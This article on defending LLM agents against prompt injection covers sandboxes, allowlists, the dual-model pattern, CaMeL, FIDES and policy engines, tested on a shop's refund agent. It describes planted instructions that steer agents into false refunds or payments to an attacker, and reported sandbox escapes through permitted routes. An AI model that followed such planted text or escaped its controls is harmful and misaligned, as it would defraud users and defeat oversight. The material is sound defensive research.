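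Start-up time matters more for agents that run many tiny programs. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and small virtual machines are too cumbersome for a script that finishes in 50 milliseconds, and proposes confined processes with a target start-up time below 10 milliseconds. Ghosh uses Firecracker, a pared-down virtual machine system that starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds, which is fast enough to give each of the shop's 300 daily tickets its own machine.

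Inconvenience may be the more serious drawback. *SideKernel* (2026) compared its own virtual-machine sandbox for coding agents with four others on 23 tests of things a developer might want to do. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while the other three passed 12. The paper warns against generalising from these scores, partly because the products serve different purposes. Still, a developer whose sandbox fails at half their ordinary tasks will be tempted to run the agent without it.

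### Network routes and single-use machines

The shop's scripts don't need to contact most of the internet. A network allowlist names the destinations they may reach. All their traffic must pass through a monitored gateway, which applies the list and records each attempt. In Tracekit Box, the virtual machine has no network card, so the host's proxy is its only route out. The proxy refuses addresses on the operator's internal network even if they are on the allowlist. When the agent tries to reach an unlisted destination, the proxy can hold the connection for up to two minutes while a person outside the sandbox decides whether to approve it.

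Ghosh reports that the system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, including checks that the machine had no network interface and that the proxy kept a credential out of the wrong part of a request. These results are good evidence that the features work as designed, but they don't show that the system would withstand a determined attacker, and Ghosh says this first version still lacks one of Firecracker's protective layers. On many encrypted connections, the gateway can identify where data is going but can't inspect its contents.

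Tracekit Box uses each virtual machine for one job. Changes outside the agent's working folder disappear when the job ends, so a hostile program that arrived with ticket 812 will not be on the machine that handles ticket 813. Discarding the machine does not affect anything that has already left it, such as an email, a file someone has accepted or a note in a memory store elsewhere.

### Isolating tools from one another

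A sandbox around the whole agent does not separate the tools inside it. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each third-party app its own copy of the model and its own memory. A central hub reads the user's request and chooses an app to handle it. Apps that need to cooperate exchange messages in a fixed format through the hub, which requires the user's permission.

In one demonstration, a user told a health app about recent heart surgery and then asked a travel app to book a flight. Without isolation, the model passed the medical details to the travel app, although no attacker was involved. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission before sharing anything. When the user refused, the travel app requested the missing booking details, which the user then had to type in.

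Wu and colleagues compared the system with an otherwise similar one without isolation, using an older GPT-4 model. Both completed the benchmark tasks involving apps equally well. IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the response time for 75.73% of queries, but 62 of the 103 queries involved one app or none. The average times vary much more:

| Type of query | Without isolation | IsolateGPT |
|---|---:|---:|
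| No app | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several apps working together | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

On a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. The researchers approved every permission request automatically, so the times exclude any wait for a person to respond. They also started every isolated app afresh for each query, which added time that a system in regular use could avoid. Newer models would change the times, but each isolated app would still need its own planning step.

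The support agent would gain less from this design than a general assistant with apps from many suppliers, because one ticket legitimately affects the order lookup, the refund and the email. Separate compartments would stop the email tool from reading the refund tool's memory, but a false claim in the ticket could still pass through the hub as an ordinary request.

### Where the limits fail

Shared service accounts undo much of this work. If the support agent uses the same login as an invoicing agent, it gets the invoicing agent's permissions, and the logs show both agents under one name. Beede's Slack agents had a similar problem because they acted with the rights of their service accounts. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. In their example, an attacker who takes over one minor tool gains all of that access,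 and the logs look normal because the payments are made under a trusted identity. NIST sees the same risk when an agent runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account.

A token with narrow permissions may not limit an agent that finds other credentials. NIST warns that agents may find orphaned credentials, meaning keys that still work although nobody manages them, and use them to gain more access. People often leave such keys in configuration files and logs. Tracekit Box leaves common types of credential file out of the project copy it gives the agent, but a key that someone pasted into an ordinary document would probably still be included.

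A permitted network route may also give an agent access to more than the operator intended. Ghosh gives the example of an approved server that fetches files on request and can therefore pass data to destinations that are not on the allowlist. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also escaped their sandboxes through a permitted service. Ghosh also cites OpenAI's September 2026 report that a research agent in a training sandbox had contacted an outside chatbot over a route its network filter did not cover. The operator therefore has to check what each permitted service can do for its callers and whether any traffic bypasses the gateway.

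Finally, trusted software outside the sandbox may act on what the agent produces. Suppose the support agent saves approved refunds in a file, and the shop's accounting program pays everything in that file each night. The agent could add a refund for a stranger without breaking out of the sandbox, and the accounting program would pay it with its own credentials. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as a potential attacker of the software that enforces the limits, so every interface the agent can reach must withstand hostile input. The accounting program should check each refund against the order instead of trusting the file.

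Coding agents pose the same problem because their output is often a program. Ghosh notes that an agent can change the files that control automated build steps, which run outside the sandbox the next time someone submits code. Tracekit Box returns an agent's work as a list of proposed changes. It decides on each file before writing any of them and requires explicit consent for sensitive ones, but someone still has to recognise harmful code in the changes.

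## Keeping untrusted content from steering the agent

Even with narrow credentials and a sandbox, the support agent must be able to read tickets, issue refunds and send email. An attacker could still misuse those permissions with a planted paragraph, for example to get the agent to refund a parcel that arrived intact. Developers can reduce this risk by building the agent so that the text it reads has little influence on which tools it uses.

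In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard reliably, so they describe six designs that give up some generality for better protection.

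| Pattern | How the agent works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Cause a wrong choice from the list, if the text is in the request itself |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about that one document wrong |
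| Dual model | One model plans and never reads untrusted text; another reads it and has no tools | Corrupt values that the planner passes on unseen |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Corrupt values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

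The action selector offers the most protection and the least flexibility. For a furniture shop's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest matching each customer's message to a similar request on an approved list, then carrying out the approved request. The support agent would be little better than a menu if it worked this way, because it couldn't help customers with reasonable requests that nobody foresaw.

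Context minimisation suits cases where the customer is the attacker. Suppose someone asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to grant a huge discount. The system turns the message into a database query for current offers, deletes the message, and then lets the model write a reply from the query's results. The other patterns do more to separate planning from reading, and developers can combine them.

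### Fixing the plan before reading

In plan-then-execute, the model commits to its tool calls before it reads any untrusted content. If a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email, because the model writes that after reading the calendar.

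For ticket 812, the plan might be to read the ticket, look up the order and email the customer. The harness would then reject any refund, whatever the ticket contained. But that would include the €60 refund for the broken lamp, since nobody can tell before reading the ticket whether the shop owes money. If every plan allows a refund, the ticket's text again influences whether the agent pays.

Another option is to take tools away once the agent has read something untrusted. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used machine-checked proofs to work out what this achieves. He compares the real agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same policy engine, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. He calls the real agent secure if it leaks only secrets that an attacker could also have got from the imaginary one. For example, an assistant may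 be allowed to send its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that makes it send the calendar doesn't violate this definition, because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting. But the assistant is not secure if an injection can make it send a password reset code, which the imaginary agent would not have sent.

Dongol proves that an agent is secure in this sense if the policy engine has permanently withdrawn every tool a planted instruction could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection causes only one tool call, that the model can reach tools only through the policy engine, and that the attacker can see what the agent sends but not exactly when. It covers information leaks but not other harmful actions, such as a false refund. The support agent couldn't work under this rule because it has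 to send email after reading the ticket.

### One model plans and another reads

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed a design that keeps the tools available. In his dual-model pattern, a privileged model receives the trusted instructions and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. A piece of ordinary software, the orchestrator, carries requests between them and stores the results. The support agent could handle ticket 812 like this:

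1. The privileged model asks for the ticket. The orchestrator fetches it and returns only a name for it, such as $TICKET.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to describe the damage reported in $TICKET. The orchestrator stores the answer as $DAMAGE.
3. The privileged model requests an email to the address on the order, with $DAMAGE in the body. The orchestrator inserts the actual text as it makes the call.

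The privileged model refers to the ticket only by name, so the ticket's text never enters its prompt. The sub-agent that checks photos of broken lamps can serve as a quarantined model, provided it has no tools and the harness restricts what it returns.

Sometimes the privileged model needs information about the ticket's contents, for instance to decide whether to request a refund. The quarantined model can then return one of a few fixed answers, such as "damaged", "late" or "other", and the orchestrator rejects anything else. Planted text might still produce "damaged" for an intact lamp, but a customer could get the same result by lying. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that collects invoices. A file that causes the reading model to misclassify it as an invoice achieves no more than a fake invoice would.

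With this pattern, an attacker can still control the values passed to a correctly chosen tool. Suppose the privileged model has the quarantined model extract the customer's email address from the ticket. Planted text can supply a different address, and the privileged model will send the reply there without the address ever entering its context.

### Plans as code with labelled values

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this gap by recording where every value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on that work, describes how it operates. A planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the shop, the program might look like this:

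```
ticket = read_ticket(812)
order  = get_order(ticket.account)
reply  = reading_model("Draft an answer", ticket.text, order)
send_email(to=order.email, body=reply)
```

The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. The reply depends on the ticket and the order, so its label lists both as sources. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the call and the labels on its arguments against a policy, which either allows or denies the call. Here the recipient's address comes from the shop's own order record. If it came from the text of the ticket, the policy could deny the call.

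Python is convenient for developers but makes strong guarantees harder to provide. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a Python value can change type during a run, errors can redirect a program, and a program can inspect and alter itself. These features make it hard to check, before a program runs, how information will flow through it.

### How labels combine and when a call may proceed

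CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives exact rules for agents and builds them into a system called FIDES. Each piece of data carries an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is U (untrusted) if an outsider could have influenced the data and T (trusted) otherwise. The confidentiality label is R, the set of people who may read the data.

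When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more cautious label of each kind:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here i is the integrity label and ⊔ means "combined with". T ⊔ T is T, and any combination that includes U is U, so one untrusted sentence makes a whole document untrusted. Only people allowed to read every part of a document may read all of it. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output, so the output gets the combined label of everything in the prompt.

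The policy engine then applies two rules to a tool call:

- Integrity: it permits a consequential action only if the call and its arguments are all labelled T.
- Confidentiality: it permits the agent to send data only if every recipient is in the set R for that data.

Suppose a customer, Anna, opens a ticket asking for the home address of another customer, Bruno, so she can send him a present. Suppose also the shop has not narrowed its credentials, so the order service returns Bruno's record. The agent drafts a reply to Anna.

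| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's ticket | Untrusted | Anna and shop staff |
| Bruno's order record | Trusted | Bruno and shop staff |
| A reply based on both | Untrusted | Shop staff |

The confidentiality rule blocks the email because Anna is not allowed to read the reply. If the ticket was in the planning model's prompt when the model requested the email, the integrity rule blocks it too, because the ticket is untrusted text. Neither rule requires anyone to judge whether Anna's story is convincing.

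Now suppose Anna asks which address is on her own order. She may read both her ticket and her order record, so emailing her the address satisfies the confidentiality rule. The integrity rule would still block the email because it depends on her ticket, which is untrusted. Every customer's ticket is untrusted, so rules this strict would prevent the support agent from answering any of them.

FIDES avoids this by labelling the decision to make a call separately from each of the call's arguments. The planning model has not read the ticket, so its decision to send an email is trusted. The recipient's address is also trusted because it comes from the order record. The shop can then relax the integrity rule for the body of the email alone, and Anna gets her answer. A recipient address taken from the ticket would still fail the integrity rule.

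FIDES also hides less from its planner than the original dual-model pattern does. It moves a tool result into a named variable only if showing it would make the planner's prompt less trusted or more confidential. A bank transfer's date and amount can therefore stay visible while the description, which the sender wrote, goes into a variable.

When the planner needs information from hidden text, FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's output to a fixed format and record that format in the label. Suppose a user asks the assistant to add any meeting requests in their email to the calendar. The planner first has the quarantined model check whether an email contains such a request, and receives only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. Strictly, this breaks the integrity rule, because the planner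 acts on an answer that came from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues think a policy can reasonably allow it, since a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection.

### CaMeL and FIDES on AgentDojo

Both systems have results on AgentDojo, which Muruaga also used. Its 97 user tasks cover office work, travel booking, banking and Slack. It also includes attackers' goals, and plants instructions to pursue them in the data the agent reads. Programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

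An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in 2025, compared with 84% for an undefended agent (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). None of the types of attack CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. The protected agent used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, so a shop would pay nearly three times as much for the model.

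Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in the same year, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Against an agent with no protection, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding text in variables, without policy checks, reduced that to 21. With policy checks added, AgentDojo's programs counted three successes, but the researchers inspected these by hand and concluded that none was real.

The labels gave FIDES an advantage that a real operator would not have. As a simple baseline, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. The shop does not know which fields attackers will use, so it would have to work out the labels itself.

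The checks also stopped the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. These are the percentages it completed when nobody was attacking:

| Environment | No protection | Policy checks only | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Simple average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

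Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with similar checks. But an operator who has no protection yet would see task completion drop from 84% to 50%. Some of the lost tasks were ones the policy was meant to block, such as reading a file and then paying someone as it instructed. In other cases, GPT-4o mixed up variable names or made unnecessary calls.

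A better model makes fewer of those mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Models have improved a great deal since then and would probably fail fewer tasks because of confusion, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids. CaMeL's smaller loss doesn't show that it is the better design, because its evaluation used a newer model, o3, and different policies.

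AgentDojo also suits these designs rather well. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that only six of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or policy along the way. Wang and colleagues tested tasks that depend on what the agent reads, as much of the support agent's work does. Some defences that restrict an agent's actions cost up to three times as much as no defence, or refused complex tasks so early that the agent became useless. Narisetty and colleagues also cite AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more realistic tasks, on which CaMeL blocked too much.

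### Attackers who adapt to the defence

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and predate these defences, whereas real attackers can study a defence and adapt. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the main weakness in the evidence, because the same kind of testing had already misled the field. Nasr and colleagues examined twelve earlier defences, most of which tried to recognise malicious text or train the model to ignore it. Earlier tests of most of these defences had found almost no successful attacks, but when Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each one, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

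Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a set of permission rules. They used the office, banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo and an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and averaged the results over three runs:

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
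| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, attack adapted to it | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did no better than the standard one. However, Progent required about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the agent completed far fewer tasks. The attacks on office tasks all failed even without a defence, so the evidence for protection comes entirely from the banking and Slack tasks.

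The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tried only one adapted attack, and they acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a poor attack as much as a strong defence. The model was small, the work had no peer review, and the researchers' company, LaunchSafe, is building security tools on the same approach. They did not test CaMeL or FIDES. Such systems will still probably hold up better than text filters, because an attacker can't get past a fixed rule just by rewording the message. The attacker has to find a harmful action that the rule allows or corrupt the information the rule relies on.

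### What the guarantees leave out

The rules allow some harmful actions that fit the user's request. Xiang and colleagues discuss CaMeL's policy for sending money in AgentDojo, which requires the recipient to come from the user. If a user writes "Pay Joe back for the bouquet of flowers he bought at Store XYZ" and the agent looks up the price online, a planted price could make it pay far too much. The policy would permit the payment because the recipient is correct. The same policy would block a user's request to pay a bill from their inbox, because the payee's details come from the bill rather than from the user. The shop has a similar problem with refunds, since a rule can limit the refund on ticket 812 to €60 but can't establish whether the lamp is broken.

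These systems also generally trust whatever the user types. If an employee pastes a customer's message containing planted instructions into a request, the system labels those instructions as trusted and treats them as the employee's own.

Labels can be wrong in less obvious ways. The example with Anna and Bruno treated the shop's order records as trusted, as many developers would. But customers type their own delivery addresses and gift messages, so parts of each record are untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed specified well enough how to assign the first labels. They add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Notes that the agent saves in memory also need labels that last as long as the notes.

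Planted instructions can also do harm without redirecting any tool. They can still make the quarantined model in the dual-model pattern write a false summary, and Dongol's framework treats such corrupted answers as a separate kind of injection. An employee who reads a false summary saying that a lamp "arrived in pieces" may approve a refund in good faith. CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded such harms from their goals. Costa and colleagues likewise did not count an attack as successful if it only changed text, without altering the agent's actions or revealing anything confidential.

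An agent can leak confidential information through its choice of action, even if it never sends the data itself. If the support agent replies "we can't discuss other customers' orders" when Bruno has an order and "no such customer" when he doesn't, Anna learns whether he shops there. FIDES tracks the direct movement of data but not these indirect leaks. Blocking all of them would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent reads something confidential. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks in its own system.

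The rules will sometimes block a legitimate action, and a person or a model then has to decide whether to make an exception. CaMeL can ask the user, but users who get frequent requests may start approving them without looking. A language model can update Progent's permission rules during a task, and Xiang and colleagues point out that this model reads unrestricted text from outside. An attacker who can influence the model's decisions may be able to change the rules.

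### Narrowing what the model has to get right

Xiang and colleagues accept that agents will still need models and people to make some security decisions, because fixed plans break too easily. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales, but the billing service has replaced the address the agent planned to use. A useful agent has to read the new documentation and change its plan. A simple rule isn't enough to determine whether the new address belongs to the same service or introduces a risky new source of data, because the answer depends on what the documentation means and what the user wanted.

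They argue that the structure around a model is still valuable, because it can limit what the model reads and what it decides. The system could show the model that judges the change a short record instead of the documentation. The record would contain the user's task, the old address, the proposed address and the step it affects. The model would then decide only whether the change fits the task, and would no longer have to resist any instruction that a document might contain. Developers could train and test a model for this one decision much more thoroughly than for everything an agent might read.

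A model can also write a check before any untrusted text arrives. If the user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the model could write a short program that takes the figure from one table cell, accepts only digits and punctuation, and ignores the surrounding paragraphs. The program can't follow an instruction hidden in those paragraphs, but it would still accept a false number in that cell.

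Xiang and colleagues concede that a system which relies on a model's judgement cannot offer a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make simple attacks fail and sophisticated ones require substantial resources. Their position paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how much narrowing the model's decisions would reduce successful attacks. Even a short record can include something an attacker chose, such as the proposed address.

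The argument is strongest when the remaining decision is small and a mistake costs little. If the support agent's reading model only sorts tickets into "damaged", "late" and "other", it may misclassify a ticket about a lamp. That mistake can cost the shop €60, but the order record still determines who receives the money and who receives the email.

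## Checking each action before it takes effect

The support agent can pay a refund only by requesting a tool call, no matter what it has read. The policy engine decides whether to allow the call by checking it against written rules and facts the engine looks up itself.

### One refund through the policy engine

On ticket 812, the model requests a €60 refund for the broken lamp. The harness sends this request to the policy engine before anything reaches the payment service. The engine then works through four steps:

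1. It saves a copy of the tool's name and arguments, so that nothing can change them between the check and the payment.
2. It looks up who is logged in on the ticket, who owns the order, what the lamp cost and how much the shop has already refunded. It ignores anything the model claims about these facts, since the model may be repeating the ticket.
3. It compares the call and the facts with the shop's rules.
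4. It allows the call, denies it or holds it for an employee.

After a denial, the agent can often still do something useful. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy engine that returns an error message giving the reason for the denial and repeating the user's task. The support agent could then tell the customer that an employee will look at the claim. Progent can also stop the agent or ask the user what to do.

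### Unchecked routes and failed lookups

Security engineers use the term "reference monitor" for a component that checks each action before it takes effect. *Science of Security Historical Perspective* traces the idea to Anderson's work in 1972. A reference monitor has to intercept every event the policy covers, block any event that would break the policy, and be safe from tampering.

Covering every event is difficult because the agent may have ways to move money other than the refund tool. A script could call the payment service directly, a sub-agent could have its own refund tool, and the nightly accounting program might pay whatever it finds in a file. An attacker needs only one unchecked route. The simplest solution is to give only the policy engine the payment credential, so the payment service rejects requests from anywhere else.

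Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its external tools without changing the agent's code. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy cannot check tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools never pass through it. Developers can check these tools too by adding Progent to the agent's own software, which takes a few lines of code.

The engine also has to deny a call when it cannot tell whether the call is allowed. Suppose the order database doesn't answer, so the engine cannot check who owns the lamp. If it allowed the refund anyway, an attacker could get around the ownership rule by overloading the database. Progent denies any call that matches no rule. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that refuses any call if it has no description of the tool or the arguments. Denying these calls will sometimes delay an honest customer's refund, but the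 shop can pay that refund the next day, and it may never recover one it paid to the wrong person.

Because the payment service's reply may be lost, the engine should count the €60 as spent before it sends the request, and subtract it only if the service confirms that it did not pay. A repeated request would then bring the total above the lamp's price. PACE likewise records a call that returned no output, because the call may still have taken effect.

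### A refund policy and its gaps

The shop's policy lets the agent refund only orders that belong to the requester, up to €200 per refund and €500 per day. A refund that would exceed either limit goes to an employee.

```
on refund(order_id, amount):
    requester = customer logged in on this ticket
    order     = shop_records.find(order_id)

    if a lookup failed:                         deny
    if order.owner != requester:                deny
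    if amount <= 0:                             deny
    if order.refunded + amount > order.price:   deny
    if amount > 200:                            hold
    if refunded_today + amount > 500:           hold

    add amount to order.refunded and refunded_today
    allow
```

The engine stops at the first rule that applies. None applies to the first €60 request on ticket 812, so it allows the refund. Each rule stops a different attack:

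| Rule | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| Failed lookup | An attacker overloads the order database so that nobody can check ownership |
| Owner | A planted paragraph tells the agent to refund a stranger's order |
| Positive amount | A "refund" of −€400 lowers the day's total and makes room for more fraud |
| Price | A customer who has already had €60 for the lamp persuades the agent to pay again |
| €200 limit | A customer falsely reports a broken €900 sofa |
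| €500 daily total | Twenty accounts each claim €60 for a lamp; the ninth claim goes to an employee |

The engine has to check the totals and update them in one indivisible step. Otherwise two copies of the agent could both find €60 left in the day's budget and both spend it. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents IntentCap, a system that checks a permission and uses it up in a single operation.

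None of the rules stops a customer who falsely claims that a €60 lamp arrived broken, because the shop's records don't show the lamp's condition. The shop can ask for a photo or the return of the lamp, or accept some fraud to keep refunds quick.

### What a halting monitor can enforce

A monitor cannot enforce some policies even when its records are complete. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) derives a limit on monitors that can only halt the program they watch. Such a monitor can check what the program has done and what it is about to do, but not what it would do later.

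Let σ be a run of the program, and let P(σ) mean that the policy permits that run. A halting monitor can enforce the policy only if the policy judges each run on its own and meets two conditions:

- If P(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. Nothing that happens later can make a bad run acceptable.
- If P(σ) is false, then P is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some finite i. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

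Policies that meet these requirements are called safety properties, and they rule out specific bad events. Schneider proved that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties. The daily refund limit is a safety property because once the agent has paid €560 without approval, no later step can undo the breach. The monitor can halt the agent just before the payment that would cause the breach.

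The policy "The customer is eventually repaid" fails the first condition. If the customer hasn't been repaid by Monday evening, ending the run then would break the policy, but a payment on Tuesday would satisfy it. A monitor that halts the agent on Monday therefore guarantees a violation, yet the payment may never come even if the monitor lets the agent continue.

A requirement that something eventually happens becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. Schneider gives the example of access to a shared resource, where a fixed maximum wait is a safety property but "nobody waits forever" is not. He also notes that not every safety property can be enforced in practice. If the shop promises repayment within 14 days, a monitor can detect a missed deadline, but halting the agent won't pay the customer. The shop needs a separate process for overdue claims, such as a list that an employee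 works through each morning.

### Monitors that edit

A monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert others can enforce more policies than one that can only halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that such monitors, called edit automata, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

Suppose the shop requires a refund to follow every email that promises one. A halting monitor cannot enforce this rule, because the rule is broken from the time the email is sent until the refund is paid, even if the agent is about to pay. An editing monitor can hold the email until the agent requests the refund, then release both together. If the agent never requests the refund, the email is never sent.

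An editing monitor could also help with eventual repayment by inserting a payment that the agent missed. This would work only if the payment service eventually accepts the request and the monitor has a reliable record that the shop owes the money. The monitor would then be spending money itself, so its payments would also have to comply with the refund policy.

Ligatti and colleagues say a good monitor should be sound, meaning that whatever it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves behaviour that already complies. An engine that denies every refund is sound but not transparent. Any measurement of how many attacks an engine stops should therefore come with a measurement of how many legitimate tasks it still allows.

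### Who writes the rules

The shop can write its refund policy by hand because the agent has few tools and does the same jobs every day. A general assistant may get a request that nobody has written rules for, and researchers have tried several ways to supply those rules.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing rules in advance. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response, such as stopping the agent, asking the user or inserting an action. For example, a transfer to anyone outside the user's family could trigger a request for confirmation. The conditions can be ordinary program code, so AgentSpec could express the whole refund policy. However, it intervenes only when a rule applies, so an action that nobody anticipated would go ahead unless the shop added its own rule to deny everything else.

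Progent has a language model read the user's task and write a policy, a list of permitted tools and arguments, before the agent has seen any untrusted content. The model may propose changes when the agent learns something new. A new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no calls that the current policy forbids, which is checked by a solver, a program that settles logical questions. Any policy that adds permissions needs approval. Progent's conditions refer only to a call's own arguments, so they can cap a single refund at €200 but can't directly cap the daily total.

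PACE uses ordinary software, not a language model, to write and apply its rules. It turns the user's authenticated request into permissions with limits on purpose, resources, arguments, budget and time. Just before each call, it checks whether those permissions cover every effect of the call and whether untrusted or secret data could reach a harmful effect.

IntentCap restricts which sources may fill in each part of a call. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from PDFs and report the result in a named GitHub repository. Text from a PDF may go into the report, but only the user's request may supply the repository's name. A language model proposes a short-lived permission for the action, and a fixed checker verifies where each value came from. The permission may allow less than the user authorised, but not more.

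| System | Who writes the rules | When they change | Attacks or hazards | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | People, or a model in advance | Between tasks | Household robot: up to 79% of hazardous tasks carried out, depending on the type, reduced to 0% | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| Progent | A model, from the user's task; people can add fixed rules | During a task | AgentDojo: attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
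| PACE | Software, from the user's request and prepared tool descriptions | With each request | AgentDojo, most successful attack type: 48–100% fell to 0–8.1% across three models | Fell by at most 2.9 percentage points |
| IntentCap | A model proposes; a fixed checker decides | For each action | Accepted none of the 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from benchmarks that it should have refused | Covered all 3,813 legitimate actions tested |

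These figures come from different tests, so they don't show which system is best. IntentCap's figures are the furthest from real use because Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events instead of attacking a working agent. They have not yet tested attackers who adapt to the system. Their most useful result came when they removed the separation between sources and treated all four types as equally trusted. The checker then wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have denied.

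Progent's results depend on the test. Li and colleagues ran it on MCPTox, a benchmark with attacks hidden in tool descriptions. Attacks still succeeded 8.8–46.4% of the time, depending on the model, and the refusal rate rose from 0.2–28% to 46–78%. They were comparing Progent with their own system, so they had a reason to prefer a poor result for Progent. But Narisetty and colleagues also found that a small model completed far fewer tasks with Progent.

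PACE has the broadest evidence. Li and colleagues report that it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. They also searched for new attacks on 30 targets, and found ones that worked on 21 against an undefended agent and on none against PACE. With so few targets, the true success rate against PACE could plausibly be as high as 11%. The version they tested is looser than the one their proofs cover, because it can restore a call that one of its two checks has blocked. PACE cut task completion from 66.7% to 33.3% on a smaller set of tasks from the AgentDyn benchmark.

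AgentSpec's hand-written rules also did well with a coding agent given deliberately risky instructions, flagging 333 of its 422 attempts to run code. Most of the 89 misses came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested fault. Rules written by a model were less thorough. Those that OpenAI's o1 wrote for the household robot caught about 71% of the hazards.

A short hand-written policy is probably better for the support agent, because an employee can read all of it and no ticket can change it. A general assistant has to get its rules from the user's request, so it needs a reliable record of that request.

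### Permissions after the history is summarized

Compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier messages with a summary, puts that record at risk in long conversations. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. A policy generator that looks for the user's latest request will then find text that a model wrote, which may include material from untrusted documents.

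In one experiment, a user gave an agent their landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, which came from an attacker, listed a different account number but contained no instructions. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Fei and colleagues had Progent derive a policy from the summary, and it allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When a newer model wrote the policy, the rate was still 59%. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed payment to that account.

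Compaction can also lose information. In the banking tests, 410 summaries left out the attacker's account number, yet 78 of the resulting policies would still have allowed the attacker's transfer, often because they did not restrict the recipient. In a sample of these 78 cases, the agent read the planted text again and completed the attacker's transfer in 26 of 80 runs.

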